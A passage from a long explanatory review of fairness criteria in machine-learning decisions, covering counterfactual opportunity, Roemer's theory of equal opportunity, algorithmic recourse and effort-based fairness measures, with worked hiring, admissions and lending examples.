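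The causal model is an assumption too. It includes only race and sex as causes of LSAT scores, so family income, private tutoring and the quality of a student's school become part of the residual. The model then treats them as things a student could change. *Counterfactual Fairness* offers another model of the same data, in which an unobserved variable called knowledge affects a student's LSAT score, earlier grades and law school grades. An analyst who used that model might choose knowledge as the opportunity set instead of the residuals. The paper acknowledges that even experimental data generally cannot show which structural equations are right.

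The records also describe people who had already entered law school. A school judging applicants needs data on those it would reject, who may have different combinations of scores, grades and background. The data are from the 1990s, so the gaps may have changed in size. The study shows that an analyst can compute the criterion from real records and that the choice of S can change the verdict, but it is weak evidence about opportunity in law schools today.

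### A different baseline from the definition

The definition of individual equality compares each person with the whole population, but both experiments compare each person with the other group. For example, they compare a majority law student's opportunities with those of minority students. Bynum and colleagues mention this kind of comparison as a possible variant of the criterion, but they describe their plots as measuring the main definition. Their January 2024 preprint has the same mismatch.

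Whether a predictor passes for everyone does not depend on whether each person is compared with the other group or with the whole population, provided that all the distributions are defined. If every person matches the other group, both groups have the same pooled distribution, which is also the population's, so everyone matches the population. Conversely, if everyone matches the population, everyone has the same distribution and therefore matches the other group.

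The mismatch changes the distances when a predictor fails. Under the original hiring rule, with groups of equal size and S = {Q}, the distance for offers is 0.50 for every applicant when we compare them with the other group. Compared with the population, it is 0.22 for a minority applicant and 0.06 for a majority applicant. The boxplots therefore reliably show which predictors pass, but their distances differ from those the main definition would give.

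### Later applications

As of early December 2026, no replications of either experiment were known, nor any applications of the two equality criteria to other datasets. Bynum and colleagues published their code, so other researchers can rerun the analysis. Papers that cite the work include *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), on fairness in counterfactual explanations, and *Transporting the Past*, which mentions it as related research but does not apply the criteria.

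The closest later calculation is de Aguas and Jullum's for men and women in the census records, but they did not use it to test whether the two groups had equal opportunities.

In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) study a related problem on five datasets used in research on credit and income. For each rejected applicant, they generate an altered record that the model would accept, and they compare groups by the average size of the change. They do not use a causal model or compare whole distributions, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of Bynum and colleagues.

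Their study suggests that the method of generating alternatives deserves more testing. Across 3,357 altered records, the difference between groups in the size of the required change varied significantly with the search method (p = 0.014). It did not vary significantly with the type of predictive model, but the result was close to the usual cut-off (p = 0.058), and five datasets are too few to rule out an effect. A method that looked for the most similar applicant the model had accepted put a larger burden on disadvantaged groups than one that could construct new records. The simulated hiring study uses only one method of generating alternatives, the non-informative conditional.

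## Which covariates should count as opportunity

In the law school study, adding the LSAT score to the opportunity set S made two predictors fail that had passed without it. Bynum and colleagues let the analyst choose S but require its covariates to be mutable. That condition combines a factual question, whether a person can change a feature, with a normative one, whether a decision maker may hold them responsible for it.

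### Changeable features and responsibility

Whether applicants can change a covariate and whether they should be held responsible for it are separate questions, but the answers often agree. Applicants can change how many hours they study, and most people would hold them responsible for it. They cannot change their age or the primary school they attended, and few people would hold them responsible for either. The answers differ for religion and criminal convictions. People can change their religion, but an employer should not expect them to. Nobody can undo a conviction, yet many people think an employer may hold it against an applicant.

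Suppose an employer makes offers to all Christian applicants and rejects everyone else. If an analyst treats religion as mutable, by including it in S and redrawing it from the population, every applicant gets an offer in the imagined worlds where they are Christian and a rejection in the others. The distribution of outcomes is then the same for everyone, so this openly discriminatory rule satisfies both the individual and the group criterion. If the analyst holds religion fixed instead, non-Christians are rejected in every imagined world. This example and the other calculations in this section follow from the definitions and are not in the papers cited.

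Criminal convictions raise a different problem because the definitions require the analyst to hold them fixed. An employer who rejects everyone with a conviction then leaves those applicants with no way to get the job, just as an employer who excludes a racial group does. Whether the two exclusions are equally unfair depends on how far applicants are responsible for the trait that excludes them, which the division into mutable and immutable variables does not record.

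The analyst therefore makes two moral choices. How the analyst divides the background variables determines which lives we imagine for a person, and the choice of S determines which features of those lives we compare.

### Comparing people with others in the same circumstances

In their survey *Equality of opportunity*, John Roemer and Alain Trannoy (2013) trace the modern debate among economists and philosophers about responsibility to John Rawls, who argued that inherited advantages are a matter of luck. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin proposed that people are responsible for their preferences but not for their resources, which include their talents and the families they were born into. In his view, someone with an expensive taste has no claim to extra money to satisfy it, unless it is an addiction they would rather not have.

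In *Equality of opportunity: A progress report*, Roemer (2002) points out that Dworkin's line is hard to draw because family background shapes preferences. His own theory divides the causes of an outcome, such as income, into circumstances, effort and policy. Circumstances are whatever a person cannot control or society chooses not to hold them responsible for. Effort is the conduct for which society does hold them responsible. People with the same circumstances belong to the same "type".

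The amount of effort people make also depends on their circumstances, so Roemer measures how hard a person has tried by their rank within their own type rather than by the amount of effort itself. In his example, effort is evenly spread between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. A person whose effort is 1.25 has tried harder than everyone else in the disadvantaged type, but would rank above only a quarter of people in the advantaged type.

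To turn this into a hiring problem, suppose the types are equally large and an employer has jobs for half of all applicants. The employer could hire everyone whose effort is above 1.125, or hire the top half of each type, which means a threshold of 1.5 for the advantaged and 0.75 for the disadvantaged.

| Advantaged / disadvantaged | Single threshold | Top half of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Share hired | 87.5% / 12.5% | 50% / 50% |
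| Average effort of those hired | 1.56 / 1.19 | 1.75 / 1.00 |
| Average percentile of those hired, within their type | 56th / 94th | 75th / 75th |
| Group criterion, S = {effort} | Fails | Fails |
| Group criterion, S = {rank within type} | Fails | Holds |

Roemer's theory favours hiring the top half of each type. That rule looks worse than the single threshold when S includes raw effort, because the gap between the averages doubles from 0.375 to 0.75, but the gap disappears when S includes rank instead.

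The earlier result about equally distributed features explains the agreement between Roemer's theory and the group criterion, because ranks are spread evenly from bottom to top in every type. The group criterion holds for S = {rank} if people at the same rank have the same chance of an offer whatever their type, but it also holds for a lottery within each type. A lottery that favoured one type would violate Roemer's theory, since people of equal rank would have unequal chances.

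Roemer also departs from strict equality. His preferred policy maximises

∫ minₜ v(t, p) dp

where v(t, p) is the outcome of a person of type t at rank p, and the integral runs over all ranks from 0 to 1. At each rank, only the worst-off type counts. A policy that gives two types incomes of 20 and 17 at every rank is therefore better than one that gives both 16. The group criterion has no such preference for making people better off.

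Roemer intended the theory mainly for public policy. With the labour economist Julian Betts, he calculated how to divide school spending so that young American men had equal opportunities to earn. According to David Jenkins's *Effort as Responsibility*, the policy would spend about $5,360 on each student whose more educated parent had less than eight years of schooling, and $1,110 on each student with a parent who had been to college, in 1989 dollars.

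### Is a person's rank their own doing?

A person's rank within their type corrects only for the circumstances that define the types. Any other cause of success within a type counts as effort. Roemer calls this assumption politically conservative because it credits people for advantages he would rather treat as luck. The residuals in the law school study have the same bias, since private tutoring counts as something a student could change.

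Adding circumstances reduces the error but requires more data. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, describes a classification by sex, race, rural or urban upbringing, four levels of family income and four levels of IQ. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 types, or about 8,000 people per type in a population of a million. Swedish records allow more than a thousand types, but no developing country has data detailed enough for such a fine division.

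The philosopher Mathias Risse raised a different objection, which Jenkins discusses. Roemer says people are not responsible for things they cannot control, but a person's rank depends on what everyone else in the type does. In the hiring example, a disadvantaged applicant with an effort of 1.0 is at the 75th percentile and gets a job. If a mentoring scheme raised everyone else's effort by 0.5, the applicant would fall to the 25th percentile and lose the job without doing anything differently.

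Roemer replied in 2003 that other people's efforts are a matter of luck for the individual, but that a person's own effort is not, and that people can reach any position in their type by trying harder. This explains why rank reflects something about the person, but rank still depends on others in the mentoring example, where the applicant could keep the job only by doing more than before.

Jenkins thinks the reply to Risse largely succeeds, but doubts that people of the same type are equally able to reach every rank within that type. He compares two students who both rank near the bottom of their types. One goes to an expensive private school and is idle. The other lives in a poor town and sees no prospect of a good life after school, a feeling many of her classmates do not share. Their equal ranks do not show that they are equally responsible for their results. Chance also matters, since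 a child might take up science after happening to see Carl Sagan on television.

One could add such influences to the list of circumstances, but Jenkins argues that this would eventually leave one person in each type. Counterfactual opportunity has a similar problem, because if every background variable counted as immutable, each person's imagined worlds would all match the actual one, and nobody would have any opportunity to get a different outcome. Jenkins also asks whether it is right to classify people by how well they cope with injustice, even if we could measure it.

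Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2009), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, add luck as a third factor alongside circumstance and effort, and require its effects to be even-handed. On this view, it need not matter that one child saw the programme and another didn't, as long as such chances don't favour children from particular backgrounds. A hiring lottery that accepts 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority would not be even-handed.

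In his 2024 article, Roemer replies that this kind of objection holds social science to the standards of ideal theory, when policymakers only need to get things approximately right. That defence is reasonable for a policy that divides a school budget between large groups, where mistakes about individuals may matter little, but it is weaker for using rank to decide whether one applicant tried hard enough to deserve a job.

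### What statistical criteria assume about desert

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) used theories of this kind to interpret fairness criteria in machine learning. They divide a person's features into those we may hold the person accountable for and those that are morally arbitrary. They take no position on which features belong in which category and assume this has already been decided.

A person's actual utility is what they get from the decision, and their effort-based utility is what they should get given the features they are accountable for. Their advantage is the difference between the two. In the version that Heidari and colleagues call Rawlsian, people with the same effort-based utility must have the same distribution of advantage, regardless of their arbitrary features. The luck-egalitarian version, which follows Roemer, instead compares people at the same rank of effort-based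 utility within their group.

They illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort. Alice and Bob both have five years, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. The luck-egalitarian version gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex. It may also give Bob a worse job than Alice.

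Four well-known criteria follow from different assumptions about the two utilities:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Effort-based utility | Actual utility | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Rate of favourable decisions | The same for everyone | The decision Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equality of accuracy | Average squared error | The same for everyone | The squared error | Rawlsian |
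| Equality of odds | Error rates among people with the same true label | The true label Y | The decision Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | True labels among people with the same prediction | The prediction Ŷ | The true label Y | Luck-egalitarian |

Suppose effort-based utility is Y and actual utility is Ŷ, so that advantage is Ŷ − Y. Among people with the same Y, advantage has the same distribution in every group exactly when Ŷ does, and this condition is equality of odds. Anyone who justifies equality of odds this way assumes that people with the same true label are equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that this may be false where past injustice has affected the labels.

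The same method applies to the group criterion. When records are enough to check it, the criterion requires S to have the same distribution in every group among people who received the same decision. For a single numerical feature, this has the form of predictive value parity with S in place of Y. This interpretation treats the decision Ŷ as the measure of what people deserve, which is an odd assumption when testing whether that decision is fair. The assumption helps explain why a discriminatory lottery can pass.

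Arif Khan and colleagues reject the three Rawlsian rows of the table but accept Heidari and colleagues' account of Roemer. They argue in their 2022 paper that Rawls's principle concerns how institutions affect people over their whole lives, and that a statistical condition on a single decision cannot capture it. They distinguish a principle of fair contests, under which the best-qualified person wins, from a principle of fair life chances, under which morally arbitrary facts do not affect anyone's prospects over a lifetime. Following the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, they apply these principles to three domains: individual decisions, the opportunities through which people develop their abilities, and the range of opportunities open to them over a lifetime.

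Bynum and colleagues' criteria assess individual decisions, but putting qualifications in S also brings in the opportunities through which people became qualified.

### Opportunity sets in economics

In economics, an opportunity set usually means the options a person can choose from. Roemer writes in his 2002 article that the first formal work on equal opportunity in social choice theory tried to give everyone the same set, and criticises it as too abstract to have led to empirical research. One branch of this literature ranks the sets by how much freedom they offer. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that, under three simple axioms, one set offers more freedom than another only if it contains more options.

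Bynum and colleagues also count opportunities, but they count only the states of Q that lead to a job, so the majority applicant has two and the minority applicant has one. Suppose every applicant can choose whether to qualify. The majority applicant gets the job either way, while the minority applicant gets it only by qualifying. Pattanaik and Xu's rule would rank the two sets as equal because each has two options, even though the unfairness lies in what the options contain.

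Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, compares the contents of choice sets and separates two kinds of equality. Complete equality of opportunity means that almost everyone has the same choice set. Intergroup equality means that choice sets have the same distribution in every group. If C is a person's choice set, intergroup equality between groups g and g′ requires

P(C | G = g) = P(C | G = g′)

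Manski states as a proposition that equal opportunity between groups is compatible with any amount of inequality within them. For example, if half of the men and half of the women can go to university and the others cannot, the sexes have equal opportunity in the intergroup sense even though individuals don't. The group criterion of Bynum and colleagues has the same limitation, as the earlier example of applicants born abroad showed.

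Choice sets can reveal some unfairness that the group criterion misses. Under the 90% and 10% lottery, majority applicants have a 90% chance of a job whatever level of qualification they choose, while minority applicants have a 10% chance. If the description of each option includes the chance of a job, the two groups' choice sets differ and intergroup equality fails.

Complete equality can have a high price. Manski considers a society that can offer an extra option to only some of its members, whose dislike of inequality is strongest when exactly half of them have it. In a simplified version of his model, offering the option to a fraction φ of people produces a net benefit of

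gφ − βφ(1 − φ)

where g is the average personal gain and β is the strength of the dislike of inequality. If g = 1 and β = 3, offering the option to half the population gives −0.25, so it would be better to offer it to nobody. Offering it to 80% gives 0.32. People who care only about intergroup equality would have no such objection to giving the option to half of each group.

### A test score under three views

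These theories can differ about S, as the example of a university entrance test score shows. Arif Khan and colleagues discuss a case in which one group's circumstances cause it to score lower than another group, although the two don't differ in innate talent. For illustration, suppose the groups are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 500 in the lower-scoring group, a mean of 600 in the other, and a standard deviation of 100 in both. The university admits everyone who scores above 650.

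| | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all applicants | 500 | 600 |
| Share admitted | 7% | 31% |
| Average score of those admitted | 694 | 714 |
| Average percentile of those admitted, within their group | 97th | 85th |

On a formal view, the score does not belong in S if the test is valid, because the score is then a relevant qualification and a fair contest may reward differences in it. The gap of 20 points between admitted students would show only that the groups have different scores. One would look for a double standard by comparing the admission rates of applicants with the same score, which are identical in this example.

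Under the formal view, it also matters whether the test is less accurate for one group. Arif Khan and colleagues say that the SAT, an American university entrance test, overestimates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and underestimates that of students who can't. Their 2021 paper counts this as a violation of formal equality of opportunity. The 2022 paper places it under a separate doctrine, which Fishkin calls "formal-plus", that requires a university to add points to the scores of students whom the test underestimates. A gap caused by the test's errors would then be unfair, but a university that puts the raw score in S cannot distinguish such a gap from a real difference in preparation for university. To tell them apart, it needs evidence of how students with the same score perform later.

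A luck egalitarian who follows Roemer would leave the raw score out of S and include the student's rank within their group. The gap between the 97th and 85th percentiles means that students from the lower-scoring group had to outperform more of their peers to get in. The university could remove this gap and fill the same number of places by admitting the top 19% of each group, with cut-offs of about 589 and 689.

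Roemer's 2024 article makes even rank questionable. He argues that children are not responsible for what they do before an age of moral consent, perhaps 16, so everything in their lives up to that age is a circumstance. If so, a test taken at 17 measures mostly circumstances, and very little of the score could be included in S as effort. Roemer would compensate for disadvantage early in childhood and does not think that opportunity should override merit in every later selection. In his view, medical schools should consider both opportunity and merit when admitting students, but surgeons should qualify by exam on merit alone, because patients bear the consequences.

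Rawls held that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their social origins. He allowed natural talent to affect who gets which position, whereas Roemer counts it among a person's circumstances. If the groups are equally talented and motivated, as in this example, a Rawlsian has reason to include the raw score in S, since fair schooling would have produced similar scores. A gap would then be evidence of unequal chances to develop ability, and the complaint would be against the schools and other institutions responsible, even if the university ran a fair contest.

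The size of the gap would be misleading, though, because the common cut-off reduces it from 100 points among all applicants to 20 among those admitted. Changing the cut-offs would be only part of the remedy. Arif Khan and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who are at the same percentile of their respective groups. A luck egalitarian would admit both and do nothing more, while a Rawlsian would also give Alice tutoring and a scholarship, because once admitted she would otherwise have to work harder than Bob to succeed.

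### Who should choose

Roemer proposes that policymakers use their society's view of responsibility, rather than the analyst's own moral theory, to decide which features count as circumstances. Their classification can depend on the decision. In one of his examples, a health ministry treats income as a circumstance, however people came by it, because it believes that income should not affect how long they live. A tax authority might reasonably treat some of the same income as the result of effort.

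Using society's view gives the choice some legitimacy, but it also brings in society's prejudices. A society that blames poor people for being poor will classify much of their disadvantage as lack of effort. Jenkins notes a related worry from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, that injustice can distort the public deliberation in which citizens would agree on the types.

The timing of the choice also matters, because an employer who picks S after seeing the results can often find one under which its hiring rule passes, for instance by recording only whether applicants are qualified and not their scores. A regulator could prevent this by fixing S in advance, or by requiring results for several opportunity sets with the moral reason for each. People who disagree about responsibility could then see whether their disagreement changes the verdict on the rule.

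## Whether a better outcome can be reached, and at what effort

Counterfactual opportunity does not measure how likely a person is to get the job, or how far their present position is from the worlds where they get it. Recourse researchers have developed measures of both, and Bynum and colleagues add a definition of effort to their own framework.

### Reachable sets

Before asking how hard a change would be, we can ask whether any change would work. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, represent a person's options as a set of permitted actions, A(x). Here x stands for the person's recorded features, and each action a is a list of changes to them. Doing nothing also counts as an action. The reachable set contains every combination of features that the person can attain:

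R(x) = {x + a : a is in A(x)}

Recourse verification checks the model's decision at the points in this set. If the model accepts the person at any of them, the person has recourse. If it rejects them at every point, the prediction is fixed, meaning that nothing the person does will change it. If an analyst has listed only part of the set and found no acceptance there, the result is inconclusive.

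Kothari and colleagues illustrate a fixed prediction with 150 loan applicants and two features, both of which can change from "no" to "yes" but not back:

| Has applied before | Aged 60 or over | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 25 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 11 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 12 | 25 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 15 | Refuse |

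The 42 people in the last row cannot become younger or undo an earlier application. Their reachable set contains only their present position, so they have no way to get a loan, although 15 of them would repay one. Giving them recourse would mean approving them all, which would raise the number of wrong decisions from 48 to 60.

Kothari and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently accurate model must offer recourse. A model's false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers it refuses. If this rate is lower than the share of all repayers who are in a person's reachable set, the model must approve at least one point in the set. In the example, the last row contains 15 of the 90 repayers, or 16.7%. The most accurate model refuses only those 15, so its false negative rate is also 16.7%, just too high for the guarantee to apply.

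Realistic permitted actions often link several features. Someone who adds two years to their account history also becomes two years older, and someone who marries stops being single. Kothari and colleagues applied only constraints that hold for everybody, such as these, to three credit datasets. The table shows the percentage of refused applicants who had no recourse:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
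|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the FICO data, a lender could reduce the number of fixed refusals with little loss in ranking accuracy by choosing XGBoost over the random forest. Fixed refusals are easy to overlook. When Kothari and colleagues used a standard recourse tool that enforced only simple constraints on the same data, about 99% of people refused by the logistic regression appeared to have recourse.

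The percentages under these constraints are minimums, because real applicants face further obstacles that can only shrink the reachable set. The table does not show whether fixed refusals are more common in some groups than in others, but an analyst could find out by computing the percentages for each group.

A reachable set also differs from backtracking in that it contains what a person could become from now on, while backtracking concerns what could already have been true of them. A borrower with three late payments could have paid on time but cannot now erase the record, so they might have had an opportunity to get the loan and still have no recourse today.

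### The chance that a permitted change works

Someone can have recourse even if very few changes would help. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives each feature a responsiveness score, which is the proportion of permitted changes to it that produce the desired decision. In the paper's example, a model rejects a 24-year-old with three existing loans and no guarantor. It would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

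The score could improve the explanations that US lenders must give to people they refuse. Lenders often list the features that contributed most to the refusal. Cheon and colleagues show a case in which all four listed features were either unchangeable or useless to change, although changing two other features would have helped.

They describe the score as an upper bound when the analyst includes only indisputable constraints. This holds for whether a feature can help at all, but adding constraints can raise the score itself. If the applicant in the example could not go from three loans to exactly one, the score for loans would rise from 2/3 to 1.

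Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, extend the idea to changes in several features at once, including changes with uncertain side effects. If x′ is a randomly chosen reachable point and f is the model, responsiveness is

ρ(x) = P(f(x′) is a target outcome)

This adds the chance of success, which the opportunity criteria leave out. If an analyst draws x′ from the backtracking conditional, ρ is the probability of an offer across the person's imagined worlds. It therefore reveals the discrimination in the lottery that passed both criteria, where its values are 90% and 10%, and it is 0% for a group that the employer excludes entirely.

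By default, Cheon and colleagues draw permitted actions uniformly, with no claim about which ones people are likely to take. Responsiveness can then depend heavily on the limits of the range. Take a minority applicant with a score of −1 who needs a score above 0 and whose score can only rise. If the highest possible score is 3, responsiveness is 75%. If it is 5, responsiveness is 83%, with everything else unchanged. An income feature with an upper limit of a billion, which the 2024 paper mentions as a loose bound, would make almost any income requirement look easy to meet. A uniform draw is useful for finding people whom almost no change would help, but it does not estimate a person's prospects.

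The 2025 paper uses it this way on US Department of Justice records of 29,400 defendants from New York State. The models predict whether a defendant will be rearrested within three years of release. The permitted changes include clearing the defendant's criminal history, which is impossible in practice but tests whether the history affects the prediction. Even so, 17.3% of the defendants who the model predicted would be rearrested had fixed predictions, defined as a responsiveness below 1%. The main reasons were age at release and a record of drug abuse, which the analysis held fixed.

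Sampling cannot prove that a prediction never changes, but it can give strong evidence that responsiveness is below a given level. To conclude with 95% confidence that responsiveness is below 1%, an analyst needs at least 299 draws with no successes. If the true rate were 1%, all 299 draws would fail less than 5% of the time.

People may also disagree about which changes are permitted. Cheon and colleagues suggest repeating the test under each plausible set of rules. If a prediction is unresponsive under all of them, the disagreement does not affect the finding.

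A decision can be too responsive, since some permitted changes are manipulation. In a Twitter dataset, 60% of automated accounts could have escaped detection by the most accurate model by altering features such as their number of posts. Likewise, an employer has reason to want hiring decisions to respond to training but not to keywords added to a CV.

### Effort as a distance between actual and imagined features

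Bynum and colleagues define effort as what a different outcome would require of someone, not how hard that person has tried. For an individual with actual values s of the opportunity set, the counterfactual effort required to get outcome y* is

L(s, P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a))

where L is a cost function that the analyst chooses. It compares the person's realised opportunity with their counterfactual opportunity. For a group g whose members received y, the effort required is

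GCE(g) = L(P(S | Ŷ = y, G = g), P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, G = g))

Group-level equality of effort holds if GCE(g) is the same for every group. Bynum and colleagues give no matching criterion for individuals, because they leave open whose effort would be a fair baseline for a particular person.

Under the individual definition, let an applicant's effort L be the average absolute difference between their actual score and their scores in the worlds where they get an offer. Suppose two minority applicants have scores of −1 and −2 under the original hiring rule. If we redraw scores from the population, both applicants average 0.80 when they succeed, so their efforts are 1.80 and 2.80. The two applicants are equal under the individual opportunity criterion but differ in effort. The calculations on the hiring examples in this section follow from the definitions and do not appear in the papers.

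The definition also overstates what people must do. The applicant at −1 needs just over one more point, but the definition compares −1 with every successful score, including very high ones. It also assigns effort to an outcome that a person already has. A majority applicant at −1 has an offer in every world, but the average difference between −1 and the redrawn scores is 1.17. An analyst could avoid both problems by choosing an L that measures the distance to the nearest successful score.

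Most research on recourse covers only people who want to reverse a refusal. Bynum and colleagues also include changes from a favourable outcome to an unfavourable one, which show how secure someone's success is. An analyst who wants the usual one-way measure can leave these changes out of the cost function.

### When individual and group effort disagree

Bynum and colleagues computed both kinds of effort on their simulated hiring data, using the energy distance as L. They report the results in plots and descriptions, without giving numerical values. The effort needed to reverse an individual's outcome varied widely, and was greater when qualifications were unbalanced between age groups than when they were balanced. For groups, balanced qualifications often required more effort. In both scenarios, the age group coded 0 typically needed more effort to change its outcome than the group coded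 1. Bynum and colleagues did not formally test equality of effort.

Bynum and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but pooling people into a group can produce one in at least two ways. One is that the group calculation compares two sets of scores without keeping track of whose they are. Suppose a group has two rejected applicants, both with scores of 0, who would each have scored 1 had they been accepted. The energy distance is 2 for each applicant and 2 for the group. Now suppose their circumstances differ, so that one has a score of 0 and would have needed 1.5, while the other has a score of 3 and would have needed 4.5. The distance rises to 3 for each applicant but falls to 1.5 for the group, because the 1.5 that the first applicant would have needed lies between the two actual scores.

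The second way is through weighting, because the group's imagined distribution pools all worlds with the new outcome, and people whose outcomes change more easily contribute more of those worlds. In the simulation's unbalanced scenario, fixed circumstances affect the prediction more than in the balanced one. For the age group coded 1, under a model that recovers the true equation for job success, someone with average circumstances gets a favourable prediction in 50% of the imagined worlds, while someone whose circumstances are one unit worse gets one in only 22%. The second person needs a larger change but has less than half as much influence on the group result. In the balanced scenario, the second person would get a favourable prediction in 35% of the imagined worlds.

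The effect is large enough to reverse the order for X₂, the second of the two qualifications. These are the average increases in X₂ that accompany a change from rejection to acceptance:

| | Balanced qualifications | Unbalanced qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each person's increase | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Difference between the pooled group averages | 4.8 | 4.5 |

For X₁ the pooled difference rises instead, from 1.8 to 2.7. But X₁ varies more between people in the unbalanced scenario, so a given difference adds less to the energy distance. Weighting therefore explains at most part of the reversal. An auditor who wants to know how much effort rejected applicants would need should average the individual efforts, since the group figure gives the least weight to those with the poorest chances.

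### Other measures of a group's burden

In 2019, Vivek Gupta and colleagues proposed comparing how far rejected people in each group are from the model's decision boundary. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, show how this distance can differ even when acceptance rates are equal. For example, suppose scores in two groups are normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. An employer who hires everyone above 0 hires half of each group, but rejected applicants are 0.80 points short on average in the first group and 1.60 in the second.

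Measuring effort by distance to the decision boundary assumes that people can change each feature independently. A 2022 paper by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues instead uses a causal model to calculate the effort of the actions themselves. For example, if each point of qualification also raises performance by one point, and the employer adds the two together, an applicant who is two points short needs only one more point of qualification. This measure is closer to what people have to do, but the analyst must know the causal equations. Bynum and colleagues note that the 2022 paper's individual criterion also depends on an intervention on the protected attribute.

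Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, also measure a person's effort by the smallest intervention that would reverse the decision. They define a group's effort as the average over its members. By this measure, the applicant at −1 needs an effort of about 1 instead of the 1.80 calculated above.

All these measures can hide how many people have to make the effort. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes two groups of equal size in which recourse takes the same effort on average. The model rejects 1,000 people from one group and 100 from the other, so the first group's total effort is ten times as large. The paper therefore multiplies the average effort among a group's rejected people by the group's rejection rate.

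The measures can even disagree about which group is worse off. In the earlier example of a common hiring threshold, the employer hires everyone with a score above 0, but majority applicants have a one-point head start:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Share rejected | 50% | 16% |
| Average distance to the threshold, rejected applicants only | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| The same cost averaged over all applicants | 0.40 | 0.08 |
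| Group effort under Bynum and colleagues' definition, as a difference in averages | 1.60 | 1.81 |

In the last row, the advantaged group appears to need more effort, and the energy distance ranks the groups in the same order. This is because majority applicants score higher in the worlds where they succeed, which increases the difference even though they don't have to score that high. A regulator who enforced equality of effort with this cost function would help the group that is already advantaged.

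### Effort and time in a simulated competition

Recourse can take several attempts, and the standard may rise in the meantime. In an example from Bell and colleagues, two students, Anne and Dawn, apply to a gifted programme. Anne just misses the cut-off, while Dawn's score is much lower. Both improve substantially. Anne gets in on her second attempt, but Dawn is still not admitted after reapplying three times.

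The researchers propose two measures for people who are at first rejected and later succeed. Effort-to-recourse is the average total improvement these people make. To compare groups, the researchers divide the disadvantaged group's figure by the advantaged group's. Time-to-recourse is the average number of rounds before success, and for this measure they subtract one group's figure from the other's.

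They tested these measures in a simulation that starts with 1,000 applicants. In each of 20 rounds, the 100 highest scorers win places and leave, and 100 new applicants arrive. Rejected applicants receive a recommendation and improve by a random amount. High performers have the same distribution of qualifications in both groups, but lower performers in the disadvantaged group start up to three standard deviations behind those in the advantaged group. The two groups' acceptance rates were almost equal in every version, so the selection would pass a common fairness test.

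Bell and colleagues also tested a remedy, Circumstance-Normalized Selection, which gives each group places in proportion to its size and selects the highest scorers within each group. This is close to Roemer's idea of comparing people only with others of their own type. The results with the largest initial disadvantage, averaged over 100 runs, were:

| Who makes more effort per attempt | Effort ratio, no remedy | Effort ratio, with remedy | Extra rounds, no remedy | Extra rounds, with remedy |
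|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups the same | 1.64 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Advantaged group, twice as much | 1.43 | 0.98 | 2.53 | −0.03 |
| Disadvantaged group, twice as much | 1.61 | 1.67 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

Without the remedy, the disadvantaged group had to make twice as much effort per attempt as the other group to succeed in about the same time. With the remedy, the difference in time nearly disappeared in all three cases. The effort ratio improved in the first two cases but worsened in the third, where neither group had an initial disadvantage and the disadvantaged group tried twice as hard. There, the remedy raised the ratio from 1.06 to 1.37.

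This failure arises because Bell and colleagues follow Roemer but use a ratio that compares raw effort between types instead of within them. Once each group has its own places, members of a harder-working group compete against one another, so they need more effort to win one. The ratio treats this as an injustice to the group, which it is not under Roemer's theory.

Another remedy, which retrains the model on altered records of rejected applicants, reduced the effort ratio in the equal-effort case from 1.64 to 1.24 but lengthened the delay from 1.57 rounds to 2.48. Combining the two remedies lowered the ratio to 1.06. Gupta and colleagues' method of equalising distances performed worse. In one experiment, the decision boundary gradually reversed until applicants had to lower their scores to succeed. A later version of the paper, *How Much Effort Is Enough?* (2025), uses the term "effort-aware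 fairness" for the general approach.

### Do fair predictions bring fair recourse?

The example of two groups with different spreads shows that fair predictions do not guarantee fair recourse. If the qualified applicants are exactly those with scores above 0, the employer makes no errors and accepts half of each group, yet rejected applicants in one group must raise their scores twice as much to be accepted. Studies from 2026 examine how often this mismatch arises in real data.

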